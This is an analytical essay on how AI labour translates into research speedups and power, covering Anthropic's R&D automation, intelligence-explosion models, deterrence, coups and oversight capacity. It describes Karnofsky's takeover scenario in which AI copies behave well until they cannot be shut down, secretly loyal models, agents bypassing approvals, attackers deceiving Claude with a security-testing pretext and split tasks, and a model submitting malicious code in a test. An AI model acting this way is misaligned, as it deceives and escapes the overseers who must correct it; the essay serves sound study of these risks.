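Y is output, L is thinking work, and K is everything else the job needs, such as laboratories, chips and permissions. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much L matters compared with K, and r, which can't be more than 1, sets how easily L and K can replace each other.

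Start with L and K both at 1, which makes Y equal to 1 as well. Then raise L to 100,000, leave K alone and set a to 0.5. If thinking can barely replace anything else, with r = −1, the result is:

Y = 1 / (0.5/100,000 + 0.5/1) ≈ 2

All that extra thinking only doubles output. This is Amdahl's law again, for a job that is half waiting. If thinking can replace other things moderately well, with r near 0, the formula turns into a product:

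Y = L^0.5 × K^0.5 = √100,000 ≈ 316

| r | Output when L rises 100,000-fold | Most that any amount of thinking could give |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| −0.1 | 66 | 1,024 |
| near 0 | 316 | no limit |
| 0.5 | about 25,000 | no limit |
| 1 | about 50,000 | no limit |

The same agents can thus be worth two engineers or 50,000, depending on r, which is unrelated to the agents' speed or number. When r is −1, doubling L again adds almost nothing, but doubling K doubles output from 2 to 4. An owner in that position should buy test machines instead of more agents.

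### What decides which case holds

The value of r depends on whether people or agents can make up for a shortage by thinking. If 100,000 astronomers shared one telescope and needed a new image for every question, nearly all of them would sit idle. But some might find faint objects that everyone had missed in old images, and others might write software that removes atmospheric blur. Both would replace some telescope time with thinking.

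Substitution usually gets easier with time, because people can reorganise their work around whatever is scarce. But it can also get harder as L grows. The first thousand astronomers may find plenty in the archive but leave little for the next 99,000. An r measured while L doubles is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if L rose 100,000-fold.

A laboratory can run into the same kind of shortage. If agents supply hypotheses faster than the laboratory can test them, testing becomes the bottleneck.

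A longer backlog has some benefit, because a laboratory that can test only ten ideas a year does better if it can pick them from a hundred than from twenty. But picking from a million is hardly better than picking from a thousand unless someone can tell which ideas are best without testing them. Where nobody can, r is probably well below zero, at least in the short run.

### AI research as the main test

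AI research is the most important field in which to find out how well thinking substitutes for other resources, because success there can improve all five advantages. Its experiments run on computers, so the waits are short compared with the two years it takes to study aging in a rat. The main scarce resource is chips. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build their own successors, only computing power limits the pace.

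In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's part in it on a six-point scale. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

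Claude rated its own contribution, so someone else needs to check the 26% figure. The figure is also a share of the work, not a speedup. If Claude did its 26% instantly and didn't help with anything else, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or lower, if people spend a lot of time checking what it does.

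The share of code that Claude writes is even less informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its programs in May, several months before it led 26% of the research. Researchers also have to decide what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a test of this at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

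### METR's measurement of the pace

METR tried to measure the result of all this work instead of Claude's share of it. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

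METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is fragile. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny says METR considered two explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The index also covers mainly well-specified tasks, where agents are strongest.

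METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help most in estimating r.

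Still, this is the best published measurement, and it surprised close followers of the subject. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

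### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result in three steps. (Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted parts.)

Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If each normally contributes half, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

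Better methods, in turn, need both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally and can partly substitute for each other (r near 0 and a = 0.5). With computing power fixed, tripling the output then takes nine times the labour, because √9 = 3. Doubling it, the low end of the range, takes four times the labour.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to maintain the new pace keeps rising. Cotra's final figure is a speedup of about tenfold, which means each researcher does ten days of work each day. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers working at normal speed.

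Other estimates of the labour needed to double overall progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about five times as much labour, and cites a model from the AI Futures Project that implies about eight times. It also discusses an earlier Anthropic estimate that implies about forty times.

The formula shows how much of this disagreement could come from r alone. If methods have to improve three times as fast and a stays at 0.5, the labour must rise:

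- fivefold if r = 1
- ninefold if r is near 0
- about 42-fold if r = −0.5

If r = −1, no amount of labour is enough, because output can't more than double. With r near 0, fivefold labour is enough if thinking has about two-thirds of the weight instead of half.

Measuring the labour speedup directly would therefore be a good way to estimate r. Anthropic's staff say informally that they get about a 12-fold speedup from the company's internal models, which fits Cotra's estimate. But people judge their own speedup badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but nobody has shown that people have become better at judging their speedup.

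### The case for rapid feedback

Good's intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that the amount of AI thinking is growing fast enough for something like this to happen. It estimates that the number of AI systems developers can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year. This combines a roughly tenfold increase from more efficient models with a further 2.5-fold increase from more computing power. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

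While AI does little of the research, its rapid growth hardly affects total research effort. Once AI effort equals human effort, the total starts to grow at nearly AI's rate. If each is 1 at that point, a year later AI effort is 25 and human effort about 1.04, so the total has risen from 2 to about 26. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

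MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends on the growth trends lasting until AI matches human researchers, and on the extra thinking leading to discoveries. They accept that progress would be faster in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Their tenfold figure for efficiency is also high. With the threefold gain that Genewein and colleagues use as a conservative estimate, AI effort would grow about 7.5-fold a year, and the total would rise from 2 to about 8.5. That is slower, but still far faster than the growth in human research.

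Growth models by Tom Davidson and colleagues focus on software, which can improve without new factories. The outcome depends on d, the number of times the software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its software's efficiency doubles its research speed. Each doubling of the total research effort takes twice as much work as the last. If d = 2, each doubling of effort makes the software four times as efficient, so the next doubling takes half as long and progress keeps accelerating, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion. If d = 0.5, the software becomes only 1.4 times as efficient, so each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last and progress slows down. The threshold is d = 1, and published estimates from past AI research fall on both sides of it.

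### The case against

The calculation above assumes that research needs only thinking. If it also needs chips, and the number of chips stays fixed, an explosion requires a higher d. With r near 0 and a = 0.5, software that is four times as efficient only doubles the rate of research. Each doubling of effort still takes twice as much work as the last, so even with d = 2, every doubling takes as long as the one before and progress doesn't speed up. With r = −1, the rate of research can never more than double, so the explosion soon ends.

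The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people who expect an intelligence explosion haven't justified the growth they assume. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s.

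That example is less damaging than it sounds, because an 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over the same period. Ideas can get much harder to find while each doubling of effort still produces several doublings of performance. Thorstad's objection works only if d is low, or becomes low as the easy improvements run out.

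He makes a stronger case about how long an explosion could last. Genewein and colleagues think continued acceleration is possible, but they call sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, a strong assumption. In natural systems, such growth usually levels off into an S-shaped curve, and they add that nobody knows when this would happen for AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the largest training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as electricity supply. Growth that flattened only after that would still look like an explosion to people living through it.

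In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to try to find out whether chips hold research back. In one version of their analysis, researchers could easily make up for a shortage of computing power, but in the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they hardly could. So the answer depends on whether small experiments show what will work in the largest models, because if they do, clever researchers can learn a lot with a few chips.

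So far, METR's result favours the optimistic version. If AI has doubled the rate of progress, and hardware and methods normally contribute equally, r can't be as low as −1. But a tenfold increase in labour is weak evidence about the effect of a 100,000-fold one, and the number of chips at Anthropic was also multiplying throughout.

### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree about dates partly because they make different assumptions about these two numbers. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

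Todd's extrapolation is risky because people probably handed over the easiest tasks first. The remaining tasks may include those that require judging what is worth doing, where agents have the weakest record.

AI's rapid progress in mathematics is also a poor guide to these dates, because a proof needs little more than thinking and a computer to check it. Research that also needs many chips may advance much more slowly.

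Genewein and colleagues are less sure that progress will be so fast. They think the recent pace might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but that current methods may equally have reached their limits by then.

Over the next year, METR's index should help distinguish between these views. If Anthropic's agents keep improving but the pace of progress stays at about twice the old rate, either chips or the shortage of easy ideas has become the limit. A rise to four times the old rate without unusually fast growth in computing power would be strong evidence for the feedback Cotra describes.

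### Required approvals

Permissions are also part of K, and people can choose how scarce to make them. A company might let agents write any program but require a manager's signature before the program controls a factory. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) used a simulation to study how such rules affect agents of different ability.

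Each simulated agent looks for improvements by testing one idea at a time. Let β be the chance that the agent picks the best idea available, and let q be the share of ideas that would work. The rest of the time, the agent picks at random. Its chance of choosing an idea that works is:

β + (1 − β)q

A "regular" agent has a β of 0.1 and a "superintelligent" one has a β of 0.9. If one idea in ten works, their chances of success are 19% and 91%, so the superintelligent agent finds improvements about 4.8 times as fast. If hardly any ideas work, its speed advantage approaches the maximum of nine times.

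In a digital setting with quick tests, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the regular one. When Luuk required slow approval for ten of the 100 possible improvements, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. The approvals also cut the superintelligent agent's speed advantage over an agent that chose almost at random, from 77 times to 18 times.

If one agent needs 90 days for a project and another needs ten, the second is nine times as fast. If both must also wait 30 days for approvals, they take 120 and 40 days, and the second is only three times as fast. The wait makes the slower agent's project a third longer and the faster agent's four times as long. Approvals therefore slow the most capable agents most in relative terms, although those agents still finish first.

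When each experiment took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed about 95 times as long to finish. But the superintelligent agent's lead over the regular one stayed close to ninefold, because each bad choice wasted far more time.

Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration, not an empirical model of real AI systems, and some of its results follow from the set-up. The ninefold limit exists because intelligence in the simulation means only choosing well from a list of ideas, and no agent can choose better than perfectly. Real researchers also add ideas to the list and invent faster tests. An agent that found a way to run a two-year test in a week would exceed the limit.

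The simulated agents also can't get around an approval, persuade the person who gives it or move to a company that doesn't require one. Luuk acknowledges that approvals offer little protection in purely digital settings if an agent can bypass them before anyone reacts, and that commercial pressure will tend to weaken them. That pressure grows as agents improve, because dropping a 30-day approval saves the slow agent's owner a quarter of the project's time and the fast agent's owner three-quarters.

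## Judging the effect on the balance of power

A company that drops its approvals gains most if its competitors keep theirs. Power always depends on such comparisons. An ability that every side has may change little, while a modest lead can decide who wins. Five questions help to predict what an advantage in capability will do to a contest:

- Who are the rivals?
- Which resource decides the contest?
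- Can thinking work buy that resource?
- How long does a lead last?
- What can the others do in the meantime?

If two supermarkets want the only vacant site in a town, thinking helps them only to spot the site early and make a clever offer. The winner's lead may last for decades, though the loser can object to the planning application. When two firms compete at trading shares, by contrast, an agent can win largely by thinking faster, but the other firm may copy its method within weeks.

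### States against states

Bostrom called the largest possible lead a decisive strategic advantage. His definition requires advantages big enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). People disagree about whether AI could give a country such an advantage.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The leader's AI would speed up the leader's AI research and widen its lead, which the leader would then use to develop weapons such as drone swarms, missile defences or cyberattacks that disable a rival's nuclear forces. Under the extinction doctrine, AI would progress similarly but people would lose control of it, so no country would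 win. Under the replacement doctrine, AI would take over much human work without overturning the economy or the system of sovereign states. Many people combine these views, and the paper cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under all three.

The dominance doctrine depends on thinking work to produce military superiority, and nuclear weapons make that very hard. If a rival still has 100 warheads after a surprise attack and fires them all, defences that stop each one 99% of the time leave a 63% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.99^100). To cut that chance to 1%, the defences must stop each warhead 99.99% of the time. A superintelligence might design such defences, but factories would have to build them, and the rival could add warheads and decoys in the meantime.

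In a rough historical parallel, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The United States had few bombs at first, and using them would have meant another war. A lead in weapons gives a country dominance only if it has enough of them and its leaders are willing to use them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that being first may matter less than being far ahead. A country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Whether a gap that wide could open depends on the pace of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year, at which rate a country six months ahead has about three times as much as its rival. If progress were twice as fast, it would have ten times as much, and if progress were four times as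 fast, 100 times as much.

A country that is behind can try to close the gap by training its own model on the leader's answers, which is usually cheaper than original research. It can also steal the leader's model, since a model is a file. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale they cite, where level five can withstand a top-priority operation by a powerful state. A thief still needs enough chips to run the model. If the number of running copies decides the contest, a country that steals the model but has a tenth of the leader's chips will remain well behind.

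### The incentive to race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to explain why countries might race anyway. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

| | According to people who favour racing | After Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
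| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the first version, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 3. With the corrections, winning is worth less because a decisive advantage is uncertain, and a race between the two countries is worth less because haste makes disasters more likely.

Under the corrected numbers, a country still never does better by holding back than by racing. If its rival holds back, both choices are worth 3, and if its rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back 0. But it is now stable for both sides to hold back if each trusts the other to do so, which wasn't true before. The argument therefore depends on whether countries can give each other good reasons for that trust.

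### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) present deterrence as a substitute for trust. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the cold war. If a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first covertly and then, if necessary, with open cyberattacks or missiles. Because each state expects this response, none makes the bid.

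Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Sabotage also does less lasting damage than destroying a city, because a company can rebuild a data centre or move its work elsewhere. And the saboteur risks retaliation, possibly with nuclear weapons.

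A simple inequality shows how much depends on these doubts. Let D be the harm of being dominated, W the harm of a major war, p the chance that sabotage works and q the chance that it starts a war. If domination is otherwise certain, sabotage is worth the risk when:

p × D > q × W

If p is 60% and q is 10%, a government should attack even if domination would be only a fifth as bad as war. If p is 20% and q is 40%, domination would have to be more than twice as bad as war to justify an attack. Nobody knows either probability, so the Chinese government may find a threat credible when the US government thinks it is a bluff.

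A defender of MAIM replied under Wildeford and Delaney's article that a natural place to draw the line is at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The defender argues that this research would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that states will want to sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone designs a system of deterrence, so it is better to make that impulse predictable.

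Anthropic's experience suggests that the line would be hard to see. Claude came to lead about a quarter of the company's AI research within six months, but there was no single day on which research became automated. Even METR, with internal data, took weeks to estimate the effect, and a foreign intelligence service would have to do it from outside. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies the same weak point in this kind of deterrence, which assumes that there is a level of progress rivals can monitor and interrupt in time.

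AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* lists mutual observation among the plan's requirements, along with communication, reliable methods of sabotage, and data centres far enough from towns that an attack would spare civilians. Data centres are the easiest of the things a rival would want to observe.

### What satellites show about computing power

Epoch AI, a research group, uses satellite images to monitor one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes how its analysts judged that a building had come into use because the fan blades on the cooling towers were blurred and cars were parked outside. They estimate that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that this will rise to 141,000 by early 2028.

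Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which they call the world's largest. By that estimate, Colossus 2 is equivalent to more than a million H100s. Chinese chip production lags even further. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's output provides about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

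Another Chinese site might narrow the gap. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has built a site with nearly six times Horinger's power capacity, using only Chinese chips, and has switched on part of it. If the finished site got as much computing per megawatt as Horinger, it would have about 40% of Colossus 2's capacity. This estimate is generous because some of the gigawatt probably goes to cooling.

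A country with 25 times as many chips as its rival could run 25 times as many copies of the same model, which is a lead in modularity, but it wouldn't be 25 times as powerful. The output formula used to add up the advantages, with thinking and everything else weighted equally, gives five times the output if thinking can replace other resources moderately well (r near 0), but less than twice the output if it hardly can (r = −1). Factories might matter more than copies in a long war, and China makes far more ships, batteries and small drones than the United States does.

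### Leaders against their own citizens

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, officers of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Legislators got into the parliament building and voted to end martial law within about three hours.

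Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Someone could also train a system with a secret loyalty, so that it seems to serve the public until the coup. Amadori and colleagues quote their warning that an entire AI workforce could come from a few such systems. Finally, a few executives or officials with exclusive access to much better AI than anyone else has could use it to plan a takeover and find weaknesses in the constitution.

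If an order needs n people and each refuses with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that everyone obeys is:

(1 − q)^n

If 500 people each refuse 1% of the time, the chance that all of them obey is under 1%. Real soldiers don't decide independently, since one refusal can encourage others and the threat of execution can deter them, and a coup can often survive a few refusals. But 500 copies of a model would probably all make the same choice, so if the model obeys 99% of the time, the whole force does too. Modularity therefore matters most in this contest, and intelligence far beyond a competent officer's would add little.

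Surveillance depends more on input. If 50 million people each write 2,000 words of messages a day, a secret police force would need about 875,000 people reading eight hours a day to read them all. The messages come to about 133 billion tokens. A small model priced at ten cents per million tokens could read them for about $13,000 a day. It would make many mistakes, but a government that wants to frighten people may accept them.

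Citizens also have power because governments need their work and taxes. Amadori and colleagues describe the "intelligence curse", an idea from Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. Rulers who get their income from oil have less reason to educate people or respect their freedom, and rulers who get it from AI labour might behave the same way. This would take longer than a coup, but strikes and tax revolts would gradually become less effective.

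Agents can replace analysts and censors sooner than soldiers, because general-purpose robots are still clumsy. In the meantime, a legislature could require military AI to refuse illegal orders, give several bodies the power to inspect it, and prevent any one person from changing its instructions alone. Such rules are much easier to pass while the army still consists of people.

### AI systems against people

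Agents might also take power for themselves. In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that they wouldn't need superior intelligence to do it. He asks whether AI systems about as capable as skilled people could overthrow humanity if they all wanted to and worked together.

Karnofsky's main evidence is his estimate that the computers used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. For instance, if training takes 10^30 operations and each copy needs 10^14 operations a second, the same amount of computation could run about 320 million copies for a year. The copies could earn money and rent more computers to run more copies.

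That is thousands of times more than the 100,000 copies calculated for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, mainly because the training run would be about 100,000 times as large. Karnofsky's count therefore describes a possible future, and Anthropic's 30,000 agents in August 2026 are closer to the present.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI copies wait to act against people because people could still switch off their computers. They behave well while companies connect them to more of the economy. Then they acquire property that people can't easily shut down, either by recruiting human allies or by faking records on a company's servers. Karnofsky rejects the idea that competing AI systems would keep each other in check, because in his scenario they side with each other against people.

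Most of the argument depends on that assumption, and today's agents don't fit it well. Paliskara and colleagues found that agents with different users failed to share a simple overnight budget. In tests by Srinivasan and colleagues, even copies working for the same goals left problems for each other to handle. But naming a leader fixed much of the trouble in both studies, so poor coordination may not protect people for long.

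Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument for this risk into six premises about what will happen by 2070, and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. The premises concern systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best people at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

| Premise | Probability |
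|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly everyone permanently loses power | 40% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

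Multiplying these together gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% in 2022. Someone who now regards the first two premises as certain and keeps the other estimates gets just under 10%. The fifth premise concerns the balance of power. Doubling its probability to 80% would double the total, so two people who agree about how AI systems will behave can still disagree widely about the danger.

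### Why intelligence may not be enough

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that intelligence is the main source of human power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from what millions of people have discovered, built and organised. An agent twice as clever as anyone alive would have to buy its share of that wealth like everyone else.

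Grace applies this to weapons. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. We shouldn't expect a single mind slightly better than the best human to outdo a whole society. But mathematics may be an exception, because a single agent outdoes everyone if it can prove a slightly harder theorem than any person can.

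An agent also starts without most of the things that turn ability into power. It can't vote or own a house, and its owner keeps what it earns. People may prefer a slightly worse system that they trust. Grace adds that the agent's real rivals are people with AI tools, who are also improving.

Some of these objections don't apply to Karnofsky's argument, because it doesn't rely on one brilliant mind. Grace accepts this. She thinks that AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over, while a group only slightly more capable than von Neumann could not. She also points out that only the thinking devoted to taking power counts. If one in a million of a billion copies is plotting to take power and the rest are preparing tax returns, there are a thousand plotters.

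The people in a corporation can refuse an order, leak a document or resign. A corporation staffed by AI copies would lose the protection this provides, as would an army. This weakens Grace's comparison of AI with corporations, which pursue goals, seek power and can do things no individual can, yet haven't destroyed humanity.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly for calm. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign them around it. On this view, an invention brings power only as organisations adopt it, which gives people time to respond. They would rather strengthen society's defences and spread access to AI than restrict it to a few trusted developers, because restriction would concentrate power.

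Narayanan and Kapoor also expect markets and regulators to punish recklessness. Among driverless car companies, Waymo has kept expanding because of its safety record, while Cruise lost its California permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and later closed its taxi business. Such punishment works when the harm is visible and someone can withdraw a permit. No regulator can punish a superpower this way, and a company that uses agents only for its own research may show outsiders very little. Adoption has also been much faster inside AI companies than it was in factories.

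Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, identify four steps that would have to occur on the way to catastrophe: an initial fault, its spread, the failure of people's attempts to stop it, and the loss of any way to recover. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. They also distinguish extinction from a permanent collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence, because a disaster that killed billions could still leave survivors who rebuild.

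But counting safeguards can mislead. If five safeguards each fail independently 10% of the time, all five fail together in one case in 100,000. If whatever defeats one also defeats the rest, they fail together in one case in ten. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about such shared weaknesses. A bank whose fraud filter, auditor and help desk all run on the same model has fewer independent safeguards than its managers may think.

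### Cyber operations run by agents

Hacking is the contest where thinking work most directly gains the resource that decides the outcome, access to other people's computers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing and divided the work into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

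Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, and pursued many targets in parallel. Speed and modularity therefore mattered most. Quality was less impressive. Only a few attacks succeeded, the operation relied mainly on standard hacking tools, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or secrets that were already public.

Amazon described a similar pattern in February 2026. A Russian-speaking criminal or small group with modest skills used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. They got in through weak passwords and exposed login pages, and usually moved on when a network was well defended. AI let them work on the scale of a much larger team without making them experts.

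These reports come from companies that sell AI or security, and they cover only the operations that somebody noticed. An attacker who runs an open model on private computers may leave no record with any AI company. People chose the targets in each case, so the operations are evidence about states and criminals and provide little evidence about AI systems seeking power for themselves. However, a model did submit malicious code to a real project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026.

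Defenders have agents too, and AI has already found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. The step that holds defenders back is installing the repairs. A hospital, for example, might test every update for 30 days before using it. If criminals need 20 days to work out an attack from a published repair, the hospital is exposed for ten days, but if an agent does it in an hour, the hospital is exposed for nearly all 30. A state with better agents could gain a real lead this way, but only until its rivals repaired their systems.

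### War games and simulated crises

Researchers test AI systems in simulated wars. In January 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five tended to escalate, often unpredictably, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that hadn't gone through the usual training to be helpful and harmless.

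Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a newer version of this kind of test, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crisis games against each other. Each turn, every model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. The models bluffed, remembered each other's bluffs and never surrendered. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but became far more aggressive as a known deadline approached.

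Play was turn-based and each side had one copy of a model, so the games tested quality of thought rather than speed or number of copies. They don't show whether the models judged crises better or worse than people. There were only 21 games and no human baseline, losing had no real consequences, and a model may treat an invented crisis as a game that rewards boldness.

Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate groups of players in the same crisis. The people and the models often agreed, but the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers set up the discussion. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. Simulated players are therefore a poor guide to what real governments would do and could mislead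 a general who rehearsed with them.

Winning allies is another route to power, and an AI system has already competed against people at it. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game about the First World War in which players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. It scored more than twice the average human player and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Turns lasted five minutes, so Cicero may have benefited from writing quickly to six rivals at once, as well as from good planning. Its opponents also didn't know they were dealing with a machine, and governments that did know might refuse to negotiate with it.

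None of these games gave one side AI advisers and the other side full AI command, which is the comparison needed to test Grace's argument. Such a test could give both sides the same model and vary only how long people had to approve each move. If the side with human commanders won as often as the other side with an hour per move but lost with a minute, the agents' advantage would be speed, and governments could reduce it by agreeing to slow down crises.

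## Judging whether people can still supervise and stop the agents

Oversight means that people, or systems they trust, check what an agent does and can correct or stop it. It fails if they notice trouble too late, misjudge what they see, or can't stop the agent before it does harm. Anyone who supervises a fast agent has the same problem as a commander who has a minute for each move instead of an hour, and who can often only approve a plan without questioning it.

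### How much there is to read

A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words. An agent that writes 75 words a second, day and night, produces about 6.5 million words a day. Reading all of them would take 54 people:

6,480,000 / 120,000 = 54

At that rate, the 30,000 agents that Anthropic was running in August would need about 1.6 million reviewers. Real agents spend part of the day waiting, so the number would be lower. Reviewers could also skip the drafts and read only the finished work. An agent that uses 690 tokens per line of code, as in the Bun rewrite, finishes about 12,500 lines a day. A reviewer who checks 400 lines an hour covers 3,200 in an eight-hour day, so each agent would still need about four reviewers.

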